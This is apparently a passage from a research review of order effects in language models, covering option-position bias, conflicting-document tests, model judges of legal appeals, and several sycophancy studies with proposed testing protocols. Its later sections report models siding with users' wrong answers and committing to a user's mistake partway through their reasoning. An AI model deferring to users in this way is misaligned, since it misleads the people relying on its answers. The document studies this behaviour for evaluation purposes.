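The Martingale Score cannot establish an order effect, because the test does not vary the order of what the model reads. A model that exaggerated its initial leaning by the same amount in every order would have a positive score but no order effect. A model could also have strong primacy and a score of zero if it added a fixed bonus to whichever report came first, regardless of its initial belief. If the order were random, that belief would not predict which report got the bonus. The initial belief may also come from training rather than from anything early in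 the context.

### A minimum protocol

A test that claims to find primacy or recency should include at least these steps:

1. Put every claim in every position, and rotate source labels and answer words independently. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) also exchanges the letters A and B between the two answers. Five documents have 120 possible orders, so a tester may need a balanced sample in which each document appears equally often in each place. Another option, covered in the next section, is to move one piece of evidence through neutral padding, as in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026).
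2. Use several templates and report the result for each, because an average could hide a fivefold spread or a change of direction.
3. Measure the repeat-run baseline with the same model, settings and number of runs.
4. Analyse ties and close calls separately. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7 per cent of pairings of a model with a question gave the same answer in all 33 runs, across both orders, and the average primacy effect was 2.1 percentage points. A small average like this can come from a minority of questions on which the model is undecided. If confident answers flip too, the problem is more serious.
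5. Test more than one model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from one half. The departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The figure ignores direction, so testers should report which position gained as well.
6. Ask for a judgement both during and after the evidence.

The last step tests whether the timing of judgements matters for models, as Hogarth and Einhorn proposed for people. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) tracked a language model's confidence as data arrived and compared it with a standard statistical model. Unlike the statistical model, the language model could reach different final states depending on the order of the data. *Ask WhAI* (2025) measured a simulated paediatrician's beliefs after the first and last of a series of meetings with specialists, and found order effects in the scores.

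Asking a model for its judgement partway through the evidence can change its final judgement. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers shape its later ones. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they first had to estimate how likely the evidence was. A tester should therefore ask the early question in a separate copy of the conversation and keep both the question and the answer out of the main copy. A third copy can keep them in the context. Comparing its final judgement with that of the main copy shows how much the early question and answer changed the result. A later section describes an experiment that hides the answer to isolate its influence.

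## Lists of options and conflicting documents

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT to read a sentence and pick which of 42 labels described the relationship between two names in it. They shuffled the labels twice for each sentence, and ChatGPT's two answers differed for 87.9 per cent of the sentences. When the answers differed, ChatGPT picked labels near the top of the list more often than labels further down.

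Option-position bias is a tendency to pick an item from a list because of its place in the list. The length of the list doesn't explain how strong the bias was, since shuffling the labels changed 69.3 per cent of answers on a test with 28 emotion labels but only 32.8 per cent on a test with 60 labels for users' requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on position more when the task was harder. They set the temperature to 0 to limit chance variation but didn't measure it, so noise may account for some of the changed answers, though it would not favour the top of the list. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering made almost no difference to how much it favoured the top.

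### Good options and poor options

The same model can favour the first option in one list and the last option in another. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three small models from 2024 to choose the stronger candidate from pairs of résumés and the better colour for a child's room from pairs of paint colours. The paint task had no names or careers to complicate the choice. They sorted the items into four tiers of quality and confirmed that the models usually chose an item from a higher tier over one from the tier below. The main tests then paired items from the same tier and showed each pair in both orders.

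In the best tier, every model favoured the first option, and in the worst tier, every model favoured the second. The switch came at a different point for each model:

| Model | Colours: first option favoured in | Résumés: first option favoured in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | top two tiers | top tier |
| Claude 3 Haiku | top tier | top tier |
| Llama 3 8B | top three tiers | top two tiers |

GPT-4o-mini tends to favor the first of two candidates when both are excellent and the second when both are mediocre. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard it learned in training, overrating options above it and underrating those below. They did not test this explanation.

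The idea also doesn't easily explain their results for three options, where some models favoured the middle one. A test that compared only the first and last positions would have missed this preference. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in the second-worst tier, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83 per cent of the time in the worst tier. GPT-4o-mini also preferred the middle résumé in three of the four tiers. Llama 3 8B, however, never chose the middle colour in the second-best tier and split its choices equally between the first and last.

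Yin and colleagues deliberately chose close contests, and for the two-colour tests they kept pairs in which neither colour won consistently. At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98 per cent of the time in every tier. That figure applies to near-ties, and order would matter much less between a strong candidate and a weak one.

In the hiring test, Claude 3 Haiku's preferences for certain names partly masked its response to the order of the candidates. It chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the experimenters rotated the names between résumés. Gender had a smaller influence than position. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 93.6 per cent of the time when both candidates had the same gender, and 92.8 per cent of the time when they did not.

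### Breaking a tie or overriding a preference

A model that always picks the first of two equally good colours does little harm. Order does more harm when it overrides a preference the model has. An example from Yin and colleagues shows that the two cases can look identical at temperature 0.

Suppose a model rates colour A at 5 and colour B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It picks A when A comes first, by 5.2 to 5.1, and B when B comes first, by 5.3 to 5. Across the two orders, each colour wins half the time, as if the model had no preference. Now suppose the model also adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the rating of the first colour. B then wins 87.5 per cent of the time when it comes first and 37.5 per cent when it comes second, or 62.5 per cent overall, so the randomness reveals the preference for B that the position effect had hidden.

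Raising the temperature has a similar effect on a real model. Yin and colleagues therefore ran the same comparisons at temperature 0 and temperature 1 and sorted the results into three classes:

- A preference is robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0 and also wins most of the runs at temperature 1.
- A preference is fragile if order decides the result at temperature 0 but one option wins more than half the runs at temperature 1.
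- The model is indifferent if order decides the result at temperature 0 and the runs at temperature 1 split evenly.

At temperature 0, order decided the choice in all 12 combinations of model and colour tier. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 showed a statistically significant preference, and in three of those eight, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times. The résumé tests gave similar results, and in one pair the model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. In these cases, position overrode a preference rather than just breaking a tie.

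However, "preference" here means what the model tends to choose, so the losing option isn't necessarily worse by any outside standard. The line between a fragile preference and indifference also depends on the number of runs, since enough runs would reveal a slight preference in almost any pair. A ratio of 1.5 to 1 is a 60–40 split, which is a real but mild preference. The results show that order can override preferences of about that size, but not how much larger a preference it could override.

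### Choosing an option and believing a speaker

A model can pick the better of two résumés while treating both as accurate. In the boiler dispute, the landlord and the tenant give conflicting accounts of the fault, so the model can't accept one without rejecting the other.

Most tests of models as judges ask for a choice between candidates. Recent results differ on whether models favor the first candidate or the last. As the previous section described, GPT-4o-mini usually chose the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?* and the last summary in *BayesJudge*, both from 2026. These results matter to anyone who uses a model to grade work, but they are weak evidence about whose claims a model will believe.

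To study belief, an experimenter can keep the answer options fixed and change only the order of the evidence. The question might be "Did the tenant break the boiler? Answer yes or no", with the landlord's and tenant's accounts in either order. If the model answers "yes" more often when the landlord's account comes first, a habit of picking the first option can't be the reason.

### Two documents that disagree

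Han and colleagues used this design for their 920 health questions. Every model answered YES or NO, and only the two documents changed places. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first:

| Model | Accuracy, correct document first | Accuracy, incorrect document first | Flip rate | Share of flips favouring the first document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% | 68% |
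| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% | 72% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 59% |
| Average | 82.5% | 71.4% | 18.6% | 80% |

The last column comes from the formula in the previous section that links the flip rate to the first-position advantage. When Qwen3-8B changed its answer, it almost always followed whichever document came first. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, flipped toward the first and second documents nearly equally often, and its advantage for the first document could be due to chance. The advantage was statistically significant for each of the other five models.

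With no documents, the models averaged 82.4 per cent accuracy. The correct document alone raised this to 91.6 per cent, and the incorrect one alone lowered it to 42.5 per cent. When the models received both, accuracy was the same as with no documents if the correct one came first, and 11 points lower if the incorrect one came first.

In Han and colleagues' tests, putting the incorrect document first lowered the models' accuracy by 11 percentage points but their average confidence by only about one, so confidence was little help in detecting the errors. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen answer.

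This is some of the clearest evidence that models can adopt a claim because it came first. Han and colleagues read the answer probabilities directly, so random sampling didn't cause the flips, and nothing in the prompt suggested that the documents were ranked. But the models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning. The prompt also ran the two documents together under the word "Context", with no labels. A model might have read them as a single self-contradictory text, whereas people who compare sources usually know which claim came from which source.

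### When one source is better than the other

Labels can help a model choose between conflicting claims. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had a model write documents about them in the style of various sources. In one task, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures for the same fact, such as an agency's budget. Each document had a web address showing its supposed source. The researchers told the model being tested to ignore sources it couldn't trust, then asked it for the figure.

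When *Encyclopaedia Britannica* disagreed with the discussion site Reddit, GPT-4o failed to give Britannica's figure 27.7 per cent of the time. When the rival source was 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation, the failure rate was 10.3 per cent. For o3, a model that reasons before it answers, the rates were 1.5 and 1.3 per cent. The models took account of the source, and reasoning models generally did so better. In Fitch's experiment, too, a document's apparent source could influence a model more than where the document appeared.

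Models don't always adopt the better source's claim, especially when the documents look alike. Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested real news articles, pairing Reuters reports with reports from unreliable sites and inserting contradictions about trivial details, such as someone's clothing. GPT-4o failed 28.8 per cent of the time, up from an average of 20.3 per cent with the invented documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24 per cent of the time, mostly by answering "I don't know". When the experimenters asked for an explanation, its response typically identified the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still did not use it.

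A test of order effects should therefore include pairs of sources of equal quality and pairs of unequal quality. An order effect between two anonymous web pages might disappear between an encyclopaedia and a forum, or it might make the model more likely to adopt the forum's claim when the forum post comes first.

### Longer sets of documents

A web search usually returns more than two pages, and several may make the same claim. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, each with about nine relevant paragraphs on average. Models gave more weight to the first evidence they read than to the last.

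Repetition also influenced the models. In one experiment, Naphade gave each model only documents that opposed its initial answer. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 62.9 per cent of cases when the documents made distinct arguments, and in 69.8 per cent when they were paraphrases of a single argument. The other three models showed the same pattern. Changing an answer more often in response to paraphrases is a mistake, because a paraphrase adds no independent evidence. However, when a model changed its answer, it needed more paraphrases than distinct documents on average.

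If a search puts three copies of the same press release at the top of its results, a model could favour the press release both because it comes first and because it is repeated. To measure the effect of order alone, an experimenter has to move the copies without changing how many there are.

A model's summary can include every side and still follow one more closely. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The model wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders, and Ma measured how closely each overview resembled each article.

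On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the overview was closest to the first article, whichever side that article took. Scores did not differ between second and third place. Being first raised an article's score by 0.02 to 0.04, and order accounted for 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Order had no significant effect on two other measures, one of shared word sequences and one of whether the article supports the statements in the overview.

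Ma attributes the result to the model borrowing the first article's framing and vocabulary without copying its sentences. The result fits this explanation, but a similarity score can't establish it, because an overview might also resemble the first article if it covers the topics in the same order or gives that article an extra sentence. The result also doesn't show that the model came to agree with the first article.

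### One piece of evidence among filler

Swapping two opposing documents changes the position of both, so the test can't show whether the model gave extra weight to the first document or too little to the second. An experiment in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* avoids this problem by moving a single piece of evidence to different positions in material that gives little support to either side.

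In the experiment, a model estimates the probability of a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces a certain gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. It reads ten short reports of experimental results, one that strongly supports the hypothesis and nine that are neutral padding. The researchers placed the strong report first, fourth, seventh or tenth and kept the padding in the same order. They repeated this for 768 hypotheses in three areas of biology.

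They then took the model's belief when the strong report came first and subtracted its average belief when the report came fourth, seventh or tenth. They measured belief in decibans, a unit of log-odds equal to about 0.23 nats. A positive result means the report had more influence when it came first.

| Model | Written reasoning | First-position result, decibans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
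| Ibis0 classifier | no text output | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3 | no | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3 | yes | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0 | no | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | yes | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0 | yes | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3 trained to make accurate forecasts. The classifier version outputs a number instead of writing an answer.

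These effects are small. The largest would raise a belief of 50 per cent to about 56 per cent, and the one for Claude Opus 5 would lower it to about 48 per cent. The same experimenters found a much bigger inconsistency when they paired a supporting report with an equal and opposite one. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the pair's combined effect differed from the sum of the two reports' separate effects by 7.5 decibans.

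Written reasoning moved both Qwen3 and Ibis0 away from primacy by about half a deciban. This reduced Qwen3's preference for the first position, but it turned Ibis0's slight preference for the first position into a slight preference for later ones, so reasoning can reverse an order effect as well as reduce it. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3, because the interval for its change only just excludes zero.

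The result also depends on which positions a test compares. For Ibis0 without reasoning, the strong report had as much influence in tenth place as in first, so comparing only those two places would have shown no effect of position.

The experiment measures how much weight a model gives to one report that nothing contradicts. Han and colleagues' models had to choose between two documents that couldn't both be right, which may be why order affected them more. Other differences between the experiments, including the choice of models and the use of reasoning, could also explain the larger effect.

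### Legal arguments

Courts give each side a chance to answer the other, so a model that judges legal cases should not favour whoever speaks first or last. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested language models as judges in 20 set-ups, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed about every case, so either verdict was defensible. Four language models wrote the arguments for the two parties, and three of them also served as judges.

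When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11 and 58 per cent of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. For this test, they paired their most persuasive advocate with their least persuasive one, so the judges had a reason other than order to prefer one side. They expected order to matter at least as much between evenly matched advocates.

Some of the changes in verdict were probably noise. Suttle and Lillis measured how consistently each model decided the cases when given no arguments, but they did not repeat the same arguments in the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, gave its usual verdict 92 per cent of the time without arguments. At that rate, two runs could disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15 per cent, of cases. Reversing the arguments changed only 11 per cent of its verdicts, so order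 may have had no effect on it. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed 58 per cent of its verdicts, compared with about 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

The direction of the changes is more informative. The published rates imply the following counts, each out of 116 trials:

| Judge | Verdicts changed | Favouring the first party | Favouring the second party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 13 | 8 | 5 |
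| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 28 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 67 | 35 | 32 |

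Suttle and Lillis report a significant position bias in eight of the 20 set-ups, three towards the first party and five towards the second. They count Gemini among the three, but the figures in their results table show no significant bias in its verdicts. Their test counts every verdict, including those that stayed the same in both orders, which makes a bias harder to detect.

Twelve of the set-ups show a significant bias under McNemar's test, which counts only the changed verdicts, with four favouring the first party and eight the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the additions, because a split as uneven as its 18 to 3 would occur by chance less than once in 600 times. These calculations treat the trials as independent, although they came from only 15 cases, so they overstate the certainty of the weaker results.

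The reversal moved each party's name along with its argument, and the judge had to finish by naming the winner. Some of the bias may therefore be a habit of choosing the first or second name. Han and colleagues' design rules out this explanation for their own results. Even so, more models in this test favoured the last speaker than the first, so it isn't safe to assume that models favour whoever speaks first.

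### Which conditions predict the direction

Within a single test, the model is the best predictor of the direction of the order effect. In the legal test, Qwen3-8B favoured the first party and Qwen3-32B favoured the second, both with and without reasoning. Qwen3-8B also favoured the first document in the health test. But the same model can favour different positions in different tasks. GPT-4o-mini has favoured the first answer, the last summary and the middle résumé in different experiments. In Hämäläinen's chatbot version of Asch's experiment, the direction also depended on both the model and the format of the task.

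A model's size is a poor predictor of which party it leans towards. In the legal test, the smaller of the two Qwen3 models leans towards the first party and the larger towards the second, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also leans towards the second.

In tests by Yin and colleagues, the quality of the options predicted whether a model favoured the first or the second, at least in choices between two items. Applying this to a particular model requires knowing the level of quality at which its preference switches from the first option to the second. The finding may not apply to claims, since a poor résumé and a weak argument are different kinds of things.

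How closely matched two options or documents are helps predict whether their order will matter, but not which position will benefit. Yin and colleagues chose closely matched pairs and found almost total order effects in both directions. Order can also matter without a close match, as when Qwen3-8B confidently reversed its answer on exercise and cholesterol.

The evidence on written reasoning is mixed. Writing out reasoning moved two models away from primacy in the biology test but made almost no difference to ChatGPT in 2023. In ten comparisons between more and less reasoning among Suttle and Lillis's judges, the first party won more often with more reasoning in four, less often in four, and equally often in two.

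Hogarth and Einhorn's theory about people may also help predict order effects in models. For a single judgement made after reading everything, which all these experiments asked for, it predicts primacy in simple tasks and recency in complex ones. The health test showed the primacy predicted for simple tasks. The recency predicted for complex tasks fits the eight legal judges that favoured the second party but not the four that favoured the first. The theory attributes that recency to the limits of human memory, which may not apply to a model that can still draw on the whole text when it answers.

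The position of the question could also matter. Han and colleagues put it before the documents, so their models could interpret each document in light of the question. When the question comes last, a causal mask prevents the model from using it while processing the documents. An experimenter could test whether the position matters by moving the question to the end and reversing the documents again, with everything else unchanged.

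Of the settings here, the evidence of primacy is most consistent when models read short conflicting documents with no clear difference in quality. Five of Han and colleagues' six models showed it clearly, and Fitch's small model showed it in every condition. Most of these models were small and answered without reasoning. The two most capable models in the biology test, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, did not favour the first position.

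## Whether the first-stated opinion wins

Suppose a user writes, "I think the tenant broke the boiler. Who should pay for it?" and the model answers, "The tenant." The model may be deferring to the user, which would be sycophancy. Or it may give extra weight to any opinion in that part of the text, in which case a neighbour's opinion placed there would have had the same effect. Training the model not to defer to users could fix only the first problem, and shuffling the text could fix only the second.

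With only one opinion in the prompt, a tester cannot separate deference to the user from the effect of position. Let u be the advantage, in log-odds, that an opinion gets from belonging to the user, and let r be the advantage it gets from its position. The tester can measure only the total, u + r, so a total of 1 nat could come from deference, position, or both. Deleting the opinion and comparing the answers doesn't help, because that removes both advantages at once.

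Adding a rival opinion makes it possible to separate the effect of whose view it is from the effect of its position. Suppose a friend of the user holds the opposite view. The user's view leads the friend's by u + r when it comes last and by u − r when it comes first, where u is the advantage of being the user's view and r is now the advantage of coming last. The average of the two leads is u, and half their difference is r. Fitch's four-cell test separates source labels from position in much the same way.

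### The bet experiment

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, framed the disagreement as a bet. They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that pairs each question with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. In a typical prompt, the user and a friend have bet on whether Everest or Kilimanjaro is taller, and the model must name the winner in one word, "You" or "Friend". The user is right in half the prompts, and the user's claim comes first half the time, whether it is right or wrong. They gave each model all four arrangements of every question 50 times, for 20,000 prompts per model.

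The table shows the share of bets that each model awarded to the user. The last two rows average the cases in which the user is right and wrong.

| Arrangement | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, user's claim first | 81.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| User right, user's claim last | 83.9% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 99.0% |
| User wrong, user's claim first | 2.0% | 4.9% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
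| User wrong, user's claim last | 4.8% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| Average, user's claim first | 41.8% | 42.5% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| Average, user's claim last | 44.4% | 48.0% | 54.9% | 61.5% |

The abstract names Gemini 2.5 Pro but the methods section names Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unclear which model produced the last column.

In all eight comparisons, the user's claim did better when it came last. Gemini backed a wrong user in 12.5 per cent of bets when the user's claim came first and in 23.9 per cent when it came last. Gemini got 13 per cent of the questions wrong when it answered them with no bet and no opinions, so ordinary mistakes could account for the lower figure. They can't explain the increase, because the questions were the same in both orders.

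An even-handed model would award the user half the bets overall. Gemini awarded the user 50.8 per cent when the user's claim came first and 61.5 per cent when it came last, so a tester who used only one order would find it either almost perfectly fair or markedly sycophantic. The average of the two figures is about 6 percentage points above half, which is the advantage a claim gained from being the user's. Half the difference between them, about 5 points, is the advantage it gained from coming last.

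Claude and Mistral tended to side against the user in both orders, but they sided with the user more often when the user's claim came last, so the advantage of coming last can't be a by-product of sycophancy. Ben Natan and Tsur call the tendency to side against the user "moral remorse" and speculate, without testing it, that human feedback taught these models to be fair when someone else stands to lose. The tendency disappeared when they dropped the bet and gave the model one person's answer, asking either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?". A single-opinion test and a bet can therefore give different results on whether a model favours the user.

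Ben Natan and Tsur's p-values, which are below 0.001 for seven of the eight comparisons, overstate the evidence because the tests treat every repeat as a separate observation. At temperature 0, repeating a prompt mostly produces the same answer, so the real sample is closer to 100 questions. Gemini's rise of 11 points amounts to about 11 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance if nearly all of them moved the same way. Claude's rise of 2.8 points amounts to about three questions, and three questions moving at random would all move the same way a quarter of the time.

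In another version, two friends of the user made the bet and the user had no stake. Gemini and Mistral significantly favoured the friend who came second, while Claude and GPT-4o showed no significant preference. Only the bets that involve the user therefore support the abstract's statement that all the models favour the last answer. The two-friend version also can't distinguish recency from a bias toward the word "second", because the model had to reply "First friend" or "Second friend". The bets between user and friend avoid this problem because "You" and "Friend" each appear in both positions.

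Ben Natan and Tsur also say that sycophancy and recency interact, which they call "constructive interference". The table shows that the two influences add together when the user comes last. It can't show that either strengthens the other, because putting the user last always puts the friend first.

### Opinions before and after the question

In a test of many more models, the last opinion also had the advantage. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Each question came after up to two short assertions, one from the user ("The answer is bank, I assume") and one from a document ("The answer is bank, documents say"). The two sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted, and they appeared in both orders.

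For each source, the researchers estimated how much a correct assertion multiplied the odds of a correct answer, compared with no assertion from that source. They made a similar estimate for the model's own knowledge and expressed each of the three as a share of their sum. These are the median shares across the models:

| Source and type of question | Document first, user last | User first, document last |
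|---|---|---|
| User, common sense | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Document, common sense | 21.7% | 35.8% |
| User, mathematics | 28.1% | 16.6% |
| Document, mathematics | 19.9% | 38.0% |

Whichever source came last had the larger median share. Averaged across orders, documents still outweighed users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, and a document in last place gained more than a user in last place. But a tester who used only the document-first order would have concluded that models trust users more than documents.

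The last assertion was also next to the question, and Li and colleagues describe the effect as reliance on whatever is closest to it. This could help explain why the health experiment in the previous section found the opposite. Han and colleagues put the question before their two documents, so the first document, which won, was the one next to the question. A preference for text near the question would produce recency in Li and colleagues' experiment and primacy in Han and colleagues'. This is only a conjecture, since the experiments also differ in their models, text length and kind of source.

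Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, varied where a single opinion appeared in the prompt. They invented professors who endorsed a wrong answer to an exam question, and measured how often five models with 8 billion parameters chose that answer. Each arrangement had 855 prompts, one for each of the three wrong options on 285 questions.

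| Model | "Claim-first" version | "Question-first" version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 33.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.0 8B Instruct | 66.8% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.5% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 63.4% |

All five models gave in to the professor's claim more often in the question-first version. According to the main text, the claim comes before the question in one version and after it in the other. According to the appendix, the question comes first in both versions, and the claim trades places with the professor's biography. Either way, the claim comes later in the question-first version, so the result favours later claims. But if the appendix is right, the experiment did not compare claims before and after the question, and the claim may have been more persuasive because the professor was introduced first. Results were less consistent for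 a third arrangement, in which the claim also follows the question, according to the appendix, and comes just before the request for an answer. Llama 3.1 8B agreed less often in this arrangement than in the claim-first version, while Qwen3-8B agreed almost equally often in both.

Nguyen and colleagues call this sycophancy, although the opinion belongs to a fictional professor, not the user. They also estimated how much each token pushed the model towards its answer. In four of the five models, the claim itself had more influence relative to the professor's credentials when the model adopted the professor's opinion than when it didn't. This would be surprising if the models responded mainly to who was speaking.

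*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports a small average advantage of 2.1 percentage points for the answer listed first when a question gives possible answers, such as "wrong" and "acceptable". This isn't evidence that the first-stated opinion wins, because nobody in the prompt holds either view at that stage. The effect also depends on the format of the answer. After a follow-up message, GPT-5-mini favoured the first-listed option by up to 15.8 points when it restated its verdict freely, but favoured the last-listed one by up to 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no.

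There is little evidence that models side with whoever spoke first when opinions are stated within a single prompt. The bet experiment and the comparison of users with documents both show models favoring the later opinion, and Nguyen and colleagues' results tend in the same direction. The effect is modest in most of the models, and nearly all of them date from 2025 or earlier, so it may not hold for current ones.

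### When the model starts to agree

In most of these tests, the model had to answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its thoughts, so its own sentences come between the user's opinion and the final answer. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the point in this text where a model commits to the user's mistake.

The experiment used four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and school science questions that each model normally answered correctly. A conversation built up the user's uncertainty or personal stake in the topic, and the user's last message asked the question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko cut off the model's reasoning just before and just after each sentence, let the model finish 20 times from each point, and counted the correct answers. He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct answers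 by at least 50 percentage points, for example from 16 out of 20 to 5 out of 20.

In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village and suggests that movement at the edges of tectonic plates causes "tidal waves and sedimentation". The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, and the model favours it at first. In its fifth sentence, the model mentions the village and leans towards the user's answer. The log-odds of the correct answer against the user's fall from 5.4 to −2.4.

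In Duszenko's most closely studied model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, 87 per cent of the sycophantic responses contained at least one anchor of this strength. Only 13 per cent of the correct responses contained a sentence that had as strong an effect in favour of the right answer. The sycophantic anchors clustered between 5 and 15 per cent of the way through the reasoning, so the model tended to commit early, but after it had begun to write.

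Duszenko also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would agree. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The probes were right 55 to 68 per cent of the time at the end of the prompt, depending on the model, and 73 to 78 per cent by the end of the anchor sentence. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during reasoning and that the prompt does not settle it.

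The rise supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Three of the four models scored 63 per cent or more at the end of the prompt, which suggests they already leaned one way before writing anything. A simple probe can also miss information that the model holds in a more complicated form. The prompt seems to give the model a lean, which its reasoning can strengthen or overturn.

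The user's suggestion always came in the last message, so the experiment can't show whether an earlier suggestion would have had less effect. If much of the agreement develops during reasoning, someone testing for an order effect could underestimate an opinion's influence, or miss a change in its direction, by reading the answer probabilities before the model starts to reason.

### Sycophancy as a response to information

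A user's opinion may also influence a model simply because it is information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that agreeing with a user's factual mistake is usually a failure of in-context updating, a model's useful ability to revise its answer in light of what it reads. On this account, the model treats the user's unsupported opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight.

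One study tested how a claim's source affects whether models adopt it, using two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Each model was given questions it had answered correctly on its own, along with a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. Only the source of the claim varied. A claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed the models far more often than the same claim from the user. When the prompt stated how often a source had been right, a better record made the models more likely to follow it. When a user reported the result of a lookup tool, most models followed it nearly as often as when it came directly from the tool.

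The models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But when the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually adopted the source's. Shapira and colleagues repeated each of these prompts with the two answers swapped, which rules out a preference for one of the answers. To rule out a preference for a position in the prompt, a tester would also have to swap the order of the speakers.

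Another experiment tested whether the models were trying to please an audience. All the prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness, but some said that the user would see the answer and others that only a private grader would. The user's mistake had about the same influence either way. This is evidence against the idea that the models flatter users only when users will see the answer. It doesn't rule out that training on human approval created the habit, since a habit can persist without its original reward.

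A model can score low on sycophancy because it resists suggestions in general, including those from credible sources. In a set where the suggested answer was correct half the time, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78 per cent. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it in only 27 per cent of cases, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Instructions to resist the user, which mentioned nobody else, also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. Across models and methods, larger reductions in deference to the user went with larger reductions in responsiveness to reliable sources.

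Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared cause inside two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce sycophantic answers, and excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Then they set 1,000 of the remaining billions of weights to zero. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new wording, and general performance barely changed. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources, even though the researchers had used no examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

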